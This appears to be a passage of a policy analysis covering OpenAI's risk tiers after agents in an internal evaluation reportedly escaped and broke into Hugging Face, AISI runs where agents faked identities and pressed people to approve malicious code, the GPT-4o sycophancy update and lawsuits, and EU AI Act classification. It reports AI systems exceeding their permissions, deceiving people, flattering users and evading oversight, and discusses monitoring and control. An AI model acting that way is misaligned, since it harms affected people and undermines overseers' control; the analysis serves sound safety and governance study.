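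According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. A log would have helped OpenAI in July, when the people repairing the service did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

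### Which level the models held

OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating for hacking. Its public posts about the two incidents give no rating for Internal Model 1 or the long-running model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level.

There is a good case for rating Internal Model 1 Critical, because the agents found and used several unknown flaws in real systems without guidance. But the definition of Critical requires success against many well-defended systems, or new kinds of attack devised from a general goal, and it is unclear whether one company's servers are enough. It is also unclear whether OpenAI should rate a single copy of the model or a group working together. METR found that the agents together reached milestones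 that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Internal Model 1 might therefore meet the definition when 700 copies work together but not when one works alone.

Whether Internal Model 1 was High or Critical mattered because only a Critical model needs safeguards during development. If it was only High, most of OpenAI's rules for dangerous models would not have applied before release, and the model was never going to be released.

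Long-range Autonomy was the closest category for the behaviour itself. It is one of the Research Categories, which have no thresholds, and at most it called for a report on safeguards. Such a report would not have limited how long a model could work or required anyone to watch it. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's 2026 governance document did not fit well either. The middle tier is for models that reliably evade monitoring, but these agents mostly wrote down what they were doing in plain words. OpenAI was not running a monitor on these evaluations, so the agents had none to evade.

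OpenAI gave two explanations for the missing safeguards. It wrote in July that it had switched off its production safeguards on purpose, to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is ordinary elicitation, and it is a good reason to turn off refusals but not monitoring, which can stay on without lowering a model's score. OpenAI's second explanation was that it had concentrated monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered riskier. The surprise was also partly about capability, since Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported.

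### Why propensity is hard to rate

To give Internal Model 1 a level for its tendency to attack other systems, OpenAI would first have had to decide which set-up to test. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A company that rates only the product it sells would get the low figure and learn little about how the model behaves in the internal evaluation where the break-in started.

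A developer can rate a model's capability by the highest score anyone can get from it. The highest rate of misbehaviour anyone can provoke is a much less useful measure of propensity, because enough provocation may make every model misbehave often. It makes more sense to measure propensity separately in each setting where the model will run, including the developer's own test systems.

When thousands of agents run at once, a rare behaviour that testing missed can spread through the group, even if the average agent is well behaved. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board and that others would join once it existed. A test of 300 separate agents would miss this about 97% of the time, but in a run of 20,000 agents there is an 86% chance that at least one starts a board. In the actual incident, METR traced the main board to a single agent, which had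 asked for help with an impossible task.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's hacking exercise in late July is a useful check from outside the companies. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* probably described the same episode on 5 August, when it reported that models had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

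Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%, and it may differ a lot between models. The 19 actions occurred in only ten runs, whereas 19 actions distributed at random would have been spread over about 18. This suggests that an agent that takes one such action is likely to take another in the same run, although AISI may have counted several steps of one attack as separate actions.

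The main objection is that the safeguards were off and the set-up was unusual, since the agents had a hacking task, a live connection and no rules about how to use it. The 8% rate is therefore little evidence of what would happen when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. Nobody has shown that ordinary safeguards would reduce the rate by the factor of a hundred that OpenAI found in its own test, but if they did, it would be about one run in 1,200.

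The result is still relevant despite this objection, because developers and governments regularly test hacking ability with safeguards off, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in such a test. AISI's exercise makes it harder to blame the break-in on one unusual research model or on how OpenAI runs evaluations.

### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised an approach to safety that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and said it would involve outside organisations. The month before, according to Constantin, OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework.

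OpenAI changed its practice faster than it changed its framework. It now required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The rule still depended on capability, so a weaker model with a stronger tendency to break out would not trigger it. That is defensible because a weaker model can do less damage when it misbehaves, but OpenAI had just underestimated one model's ability and therefore left it unmonitored.

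Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and knew what to look for.

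A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In June, staff had looked at an alert but let the evaluation continue.

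OpenAI also began to set conditions for continuing to train a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped that such documents would eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. It admitted that matching those industries' rigour would be hard for AI, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

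OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest account of the new system. The system divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model will behave, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model for real work, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. IT之家 adds that OpenAI can now stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

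This arrangement deals with the July incidents better than the old levels did, because it applies to a model that OpenAI never intends to release and treats internal use as a stage with its own dangers. But how strict a review is depends on its standard, which OpenAI describes as whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

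OpenAI seems not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December 2026. When it rated Astra in September, it was still using the old one, which has no thresholds for propensity. On 29 October, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version puts faithfulness to human intent first, and OpenAI conceded that its current models do not fully live up to it. The Model Spec doesn't assign a risk level to a model that falls short.

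Outsiders may be able to judge more of this in future. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed that developers share a set of capability thresholds, based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. A model's ability would thus determine whether it reached the threshold, and its behaviour would matter chiefly for how easily a monitor could detect it. Internal Model 1 might have done quite well on that criterion, since its agents mostly described the attack openly in their reasoning. A developer would also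 have to show that it was running the monitor.

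## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, a harm no tier covered

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the July break-in because an attack on a company's servers leaves traces that its staff can find. An earlier surprise at OpenAI was much harder to detect. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too much, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Any harm it did was spread thinly across a very large number of private conversations, and none of OpenAI's risk tiers covered that kind of harm.

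### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It reported that around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

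OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller explanation. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The new signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that some of them together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

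The finished update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

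OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B results deserved less weight than they got, because the new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, which probably helped it in a test that partly measured them. Only the testers were judging the model by a different standard. Still, experienced testers may well find many updates slightly off, and OpenAI did not say how often they had felt this way about an update that turned out fine.

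OpenAI had partly foreseen this propensity. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But none of this work was part of the release process.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It said it would block a release based on testers' impressions alone, even if the A/B test looked good, and that it might let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done for this one.

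OpenAI can now block a release because of sycophancy. It did not set a score that would require this or say how many testers would need to have concerns, so the decision still depends on who makes it.

### Why the framework did not apply

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the update. The framework probably didn't apply to the update, since it covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and GPT-4o had become more flattering without becoming noticeably more capable. Even a full assessment would have covered only the three Tracked Categories, where the threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

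OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the framework. The old category might not have helped anyway, because a sycophantic model mostly strengthens what the user already believes, which takes very little persuasive skill.

Unlike the hypothetical market crash, sycophancy is fairly easy to measure, as OpenAI soon showed. It would more likely have failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because harm that builds up slowly gives the developer time to withdraw the model. That distinction is reasonable as long as someone is measuring the harm in the meantime.

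The lower bar in OpenAI's 2026 governance document doesn't solve the problem, because it applies to deaths or losses "arising from a single incident". Dozens of deaths after dozens of unrelated conversations would not obviously qualify. The document's category of harmful manipulation also fits poorly. OpenAI describes it as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, but GPT-4o in April 2025 was just telling people they were right, and nobody was using it to run a campaign.

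### The lawsuits

Reports of more serious harm came later. A New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. According to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, these plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A California court grouped twelve cases into one proceeding in February 2026, and more cases have followed.

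Several of these cases cannot be about the withdrawn update, which was in use for less than a week. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says that GPT-4o encouraged a delusion over several weeks. In another case, a man killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after the withdrawal. In a third, a woman with epilepsy died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly helped her stop taking her medication. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app the day after her death, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the plaintiffs are right, the version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same problem and stayed in use for nine more months.

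The plaintiffs still have to prove this. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and attributed it at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked people to reserve judgment because early court filings often leave out relevant facts. In April 2026, a federal judge let one of the cases over the August killings continue without ruling on what caused the deaths. He was deciding whether two related suits could run at once, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

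Lawsuits are also a poor way to estimate how common a harm is. They can provide a detailed record of a person's conversations, but they cover only people whose lives went badly wrong and whose families found a lawyer.

### Small rates and 800 million users

OpenAI published its own estimates on 27 October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They cover the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, of whom there were then about 800 million:

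| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column is a multiplication: 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. The two figures of 1.2 million are separate estimates that happen to be equal. The groups overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them would count some people twice. Press reports, such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), mostly cited the suicide figure.

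OpenAI warned that these numbers could change materially, because small errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. As an invented example, suppose that 0.10% of users, or 800,000 people, are too attached to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 wrongly, for a total of about 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users. Two in five of the people flagged would not be too attached, even though the detector would be right about more than 99.9% of all users.

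Even an accurate rate would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. People plan suicide without chatbots, and some of them will talk about it to a chatbot they already use for other things. To learn whether ChatGPT makes suicidal planning more common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or users of one version with users of another. Nobody can become emotionally attached to ChatGPT without using it, but the figure for attachment does not show whether these people are worse off than they would have been, and a lonely person may be both attached to a chatbot and helped by it. None of the figures measures the effect of the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn six months earlier.

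OpenAI could compare versions with an A/B test, which can show what a change in the model causes, but detecting a change in a rare warning sign requires a large test. Suppose a sign normally appears in 0.15% of users. By the usual statistical standard, a developer needs about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1.1 million in each to have the same chance of detecting a 10% increase, to 0.165%. Among 800 million users, that 10% increase would mean the sign appeared in 120,000 more people every week. An update could therefore do widespread harm that a small trial would almost certainly miss, even if the developer had known exactly what to look for.

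The total harm also depends on what fraction of the 1.2 million people in either group suffered grave injury because of ChatGPT, which nobody has measured. The published rates are compatible with one in a thousand, or 1,200 people, which is close to the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They are also compatible with one in a million, or about one person.

### Tests for emotional reliance

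By emotional reliance, OpenAI means attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it added this, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. It had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model since August, on 3 October, and it reported these results:

| Subject | Acceptable answers in a hard automated test, August version | Same test, October version | Clinicians' count of undesired answers, October version compared with GPT-4o |
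|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations on purpose, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of ordinary answers were bad. On emotional reliance, failures in the automated test fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, but clinicians saw a drop of only 42%. The clinicians should have seen the larger drop, because they compared the new version with GPT-4o, and *Helping people when they need it most* says that the August version, the baseline in the automated test, was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The two sets of conversations differed, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to pass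 the test better than it learned to give the answers clinicians want. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Reliance also develops over weeks, so a test of single answers cannot capture it. OpenAI had found that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, much as its long-running research model later failed to retain its instructions. It reported that its October models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations, and in February 2026 it announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its work on recognising danger that becomes clear only over time covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet reliance.

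These scores all describe GPT-5, so they are weak evidence about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Another round of training can change how a model treats people, as it did in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic without changing its name.

### Whether diffuse harm needs its own levels

OpenAI says it keeps its tiers narrow so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. There is a good practical argument for keeping the tiers narrow. A tier commits a company to expensive steps, such as delaying a release or halting development, and the commitment means little if the company keeps making exceptions. If a slightly too friendly chatbot could trigger the same steps as one that helped with biological weapons, staff would soon learn to ask for exceptions, and they would know how to get one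 when the danger was grave. A threshold for reliance would also depend on judgements that clinicians disagree on about a quarter of the time. And OpenAI dealt with the April update in days without any tier.

OpenAI caught the update quickly because the flattery was so obvious that users complained at once. A milder version might have stayed in place for months, and the lawsuits allege that one did.

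The argument for broader levels starts from the multiplication above, in which total harm depends on how many people a model affects as well as how badly it affects each of them. A framework that considers only catastrophes leaves out the number of people. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* gives this argument only limited support, because its objection to dropping persuasion is mainly about future models that could talk people into almost anything, not everyday flattery.

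The objection about exceptions applies to rating diffuse harms on the same scale as catastrophes, but it is much weaker against a separate scale that triggers less drastic measures. For example, a developer could promise to delay an update that scores below 90% on a test of emotional reliance, and to restore the previous version if signs of reliance among users rise by a quarter (both numbers are invented). Google DeepMind has already written a threshold for harmful manipulation, so companies can at least draft levels for a model's influence on people. OpenAI has the tests, the monitoring and the power to block a release, and would mainly need to publish the numbers. It could still tune a model to its own tests, and it has warned that changes in its methods may make figures hard to compare over time. The scale would work better if someone outside the company ran some of the tests.

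### The states' investigations and lawsuits

American states have approached sycophancy through consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states for records on how it keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), these states also present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency.

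OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is the wrong figure for this dispute because it can obscure heavy use by a small group. If 0.15% of teenagers used ChatGPT for six hours a day, they would add about half a minute to the average.

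The states can win without an agreed safe level of reliance, because they mainly have to show that OpenAI misled people. They are asking for penalties and for changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a ruling that a company misled its customers would not set a target score for other developers.

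The suits may also discourage companies from publishing what they find. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission about the April update. After seeing that, a competitor's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less. Investigators can partly make up for this by subpoenaing unpublished records, but they can only obtain measurements that somebody made, and in April 2025 OpenAI did not measure sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model.

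## Changing a legal risk class under the EU AI Act

American states challenged ChatGPT's sycophancy with consumer laws that predate chatbots. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI by risk. OpenAI's leaders can change the company's risk tiers by agreeing among themselves, but changing a class in the AI Act requires at least action by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and sometimes new legislation.

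### The model rules missing from the 2021 proposal

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It wanted to ban a few practices, put strict duties on high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, and make companies tell people when they were talking to a chatbot. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can be used both to write a wedding speech and to rank job applicants.

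ChatGPT only partly explains why legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, circulated a first clause on general-purpose systems in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It adopted its full position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched the chatbot, so it had drafted the text before the launch. But that text treated general-purpose systems mainly as possible parts of high-risk products. The European Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular. That December, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for these models, with a stricter class for those that pose systemic risk.

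Legislators took nearly 32 months to add provisions for general-purpose models to the Act, even though it was still a draft they could change freely.

### The classes and the ways to change them

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives four classes for AI systems, meaning finished products: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk and minimal to no risk. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the original bans, which include detecting emotions at work and exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people. The models inside these products have only two classes, ordinary and systemic-risk.

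The Act provides several ways to change a class or deal with a danger that the class did not anticipate:

| Route | Who acts | What they must show | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a practice (Article 5) | Parliament and Council, by passing a law | No fixed test | No limit |
| Add a high-risk use (Article 7) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The use is in a listed area and at least as risky as the uses already there | Three months for objections, extendable by three |
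| Designate a systemic-risk model (Articles 51 and 52) | Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | Capabilities or impact equal to the most advanced models' | No limit |
| Correct a company's own classification (Article 80) | National regulator or the Commission's AI Office | The system does not qualify for the exemption that the company claimed | The regulator sets a deadline |
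| Act against a high-risk system that follows the rules (Article 82) | National regulator or AI Office | The system still endangers health, safety, rights or other public interests | The regulator sets a deadline |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the core of these procedures unchanged. But it postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. It also put the AI Office in charge of systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with some exceptions, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. If a national regulator suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act. The office then has four months to say whether it will take the case, but no deadline for finishing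 it.

### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses only within these areas. It must also show that a new use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Commission interprets this as requiring a demonstrable risk, "not merely technological novelty or public concern".

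This route may not cover some companion and self-help chatbots. One national government asked whether self-help chatbots should be high-risk, and several respondents to a public consultation raised companion chatbots. The European Commission replied that medical-device law covers some self-help chatbots and that the existing bans may cover the most harmful. Most of the others fit none of the uses on the list, unless they try to detect users' emotions. They don't obviously fit any of the eight areas either. If they fit none, the Commission could not add them under Article 7, however strong the evidence of harm, and would have to propose a new law.

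*Article 112*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, sets out the timetable for reviews. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the bans or the list of high-risk uses. It doesn't have to consider adding new areas of high-risk use until August 2028, and a full review of the Act is due a year later. Years can therefore pass before anyone has to consider whether a harm outside the eight existing areas needs a new one.

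The Commission finished its first annual review in May 2026, 21 months after the Act came into force. It searched a database of 3,791 AI incidents, drawn mostly from press reports and covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or already covered by other EU law. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, were relevant enough for a closer look, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that the Act bans or that might deserve a ban. Searching past incidents is a sensible way to find dangers that were on no list, but a database built on press reports will mostly miss harms that reporters can't see, such as a chatbot's effect on users who never complain.

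The Commission also received 547 responses to its consultation. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so these figures are weak evidence of how many respondents were satisfied.

Most national governments thought it was too early to change anything. One suggested banning AI meant to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing law seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for monitoring. This was before Mythos Preview and Astra. The case for a ban is still weak, because defenders need many of the same abilities, but relying on existing law is less reassuring when a model may attack without anyone telling it to.

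### Designating a model as a systemic risk

A model enters the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this test once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument.

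Computing power is easy to count but a poor guide to abilities a model gains after training. For example, a model might take 3 × 10^24 operations to train, under a third of the threshold. A company then gives it tools and a little further training, which adds 0.1% to the total. Davidson and colleagues found that many such improvements raised performance as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold would. On tasks where that holds, the model now performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. But its official total is only 3.003 × 10^24, so the company does not have to submit a notification.

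The Commission can designate such a model anyway. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the number of business users and the number of other registered users. Only the test results directly measure what the model can do, and none covers propensity. But the model doesn't need a high score on all seven, and the Commission can act on its own initiative.

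The Commission can also act on a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. This is the closest thing in the Act to OpenAI's old search for unknown dangers, except that the experts don't work for the company. The Commission doesn't have to designate the model after an alert, but it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, under Article 93 it can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

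The Commission can also update the threshold and the criteria, subject to the same objection period as the high-risk list. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising an internal note that the news service MLex had seen, reported that the Commission would prioritise reviewing the computing threshold and postpone work on the systemic-risk criteria. Although a better threshold would reduce arguments about which models to count, better criteria would be more useful for classifying a small model with an unexpected ability.

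Designation also does little when a large model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Mythos Preview and Astra were almost certainly over the threshold already, and the Act has no higher class for them. The code of practice leaves finer grading to the companies.

### Misclassified systems and compliant ones

A company can decide that its system is not high-risk even if the Act lists its use as high-risk, for example because the system only does a narrow clerical task. It must record its reasons and register the system. Under Article 80, a regulator who doubts the company's decision can investigate, order the company to follow the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system on purpose.

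To do that, regulators first have to spot the mistake. The Omnibus removed two items from the information companies must register, including a short summary of why they think the exemption applies. Regulators can still ask for the full reasoning, but they have to suspect a problem already. They also had little settled guidance. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026.

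Article 82 is the part of the Act that most closely addresses capabilities discovered late. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might pass every required check, and a year later someone might discover that it can tell from a cover letter who has dyslexia and ranks those people lower. Even if the company has broken no rule in the Act, the regulator can order it to remove the danger. The regulator's country must then inform the Commission, which decides whether the order was justified.

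This power is useful because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the dyslexia problem. But it covers only high-risk systems, so regulators couldn't use it if the same problem were found in a chatbot outside the eight areas. The high-risk rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so regulators will have few systems to use it on before then.

### The code of practice

The Act requires makers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The 2025 code of practice, which independent experts drafted, explains in more detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

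Signatories must always assess the same four risks as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code also requires them to use research, incident records, expert interviews and what they know about the model to list other possible systemic risks, and then decide which ones qualify. Its examples include risks to public mental health and economic security, and risks from non-consensual intimate images.

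The code calls for broader testing than OpenAI does, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, which might reveal a danger nobody had named. For the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a newly identified risk, the company can set another standard for accepting it. A danger like the imaginary market crash, which got no level at OpenAI because nobody could measure it, could therefore still count under the code.

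The company reports its conclusions to the AI Office in a model report and must keep the report up to date. After a serious incident, it has between 2 and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm:

| Serious incident | Time for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

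These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they don't help if the company isn't looking for such involvement. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the five days would have started when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The code's main weakness is that the developer decides which unlisted risks are systemic. A developer that wants to leave out a risk can argue that it comes from the product and not from the model's advanced capabilities. The AI Office can disagree only if it knows enough to do so. The European Parliament and Council also describe the code as having "limited legal effect", and following it doesn't create a presumption that a developer has obeyed the law.

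### How intimate imagery reached the list of bans

The 2026 image generators let users undress strangers in photographs with a typed request. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the technology's popularity to 2017, but the Act's original bans did not cover it. The closest ones prohibit AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and the Commission concluded that neither applied, because the person in the picture isn't being manipulated into doing anything.

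The ban took this route:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 – May 2025 | Period of the incidents that the Commission later reviewed |
| May 2025 | Most national governments consulted see no need for new bans |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus without an imagery ban |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Users of X have its chatbot Grok undress people in photographs on a very large scale |
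| March 2026 | Council and Parliament each add a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 20 May 2026 | Commission's annual review reports the gap |
| 24 July 2026 | The Omnibus is published |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The Grok episode is the most likely trigger for the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the November proposal contained no ban and that both legislative bodies had added one by the end of March. Entrevue reports that Grok contributed to millions of such images, some of them of children. However, the Omnibus cites the spread of "nudification" apps in general and doesn't mention Grok, and the Commission's incident records show that the problem was visible well before the Grok episode. Legislators may also have had a personal motive, since a German think tank found pornographic deepfakes associated with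 fifty members of the European Parliament.

The ban began to apply about eleven months after the Grok episode and more than four months after the law was published. This is quick for EU law, and it depended on luck. A bill to amend the Act, the Omnibus, was already going through Parliament for other reasons, so legislators could attach the ban to it. Otherwise, they would have had to wait for the Commission to propose an amendment.

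The annual review did not prompt any of this. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) dates the deal to close the gap to 13 days before the Commission reported the gap. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped to write the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had not done enough about the problem and perhaps lacked determination. His criticism seems fair on timing, because the incidents in the review all dated from before June 2025 and the Commission could have used them in its November proposal.

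### What the ban covers and who enforces it

The ban applies to realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and to child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell or release a system in the EU if its purpose is to produce this material. They also may not release a general image tool that lacks adequate safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A company may still develop a model with the underlying ability.

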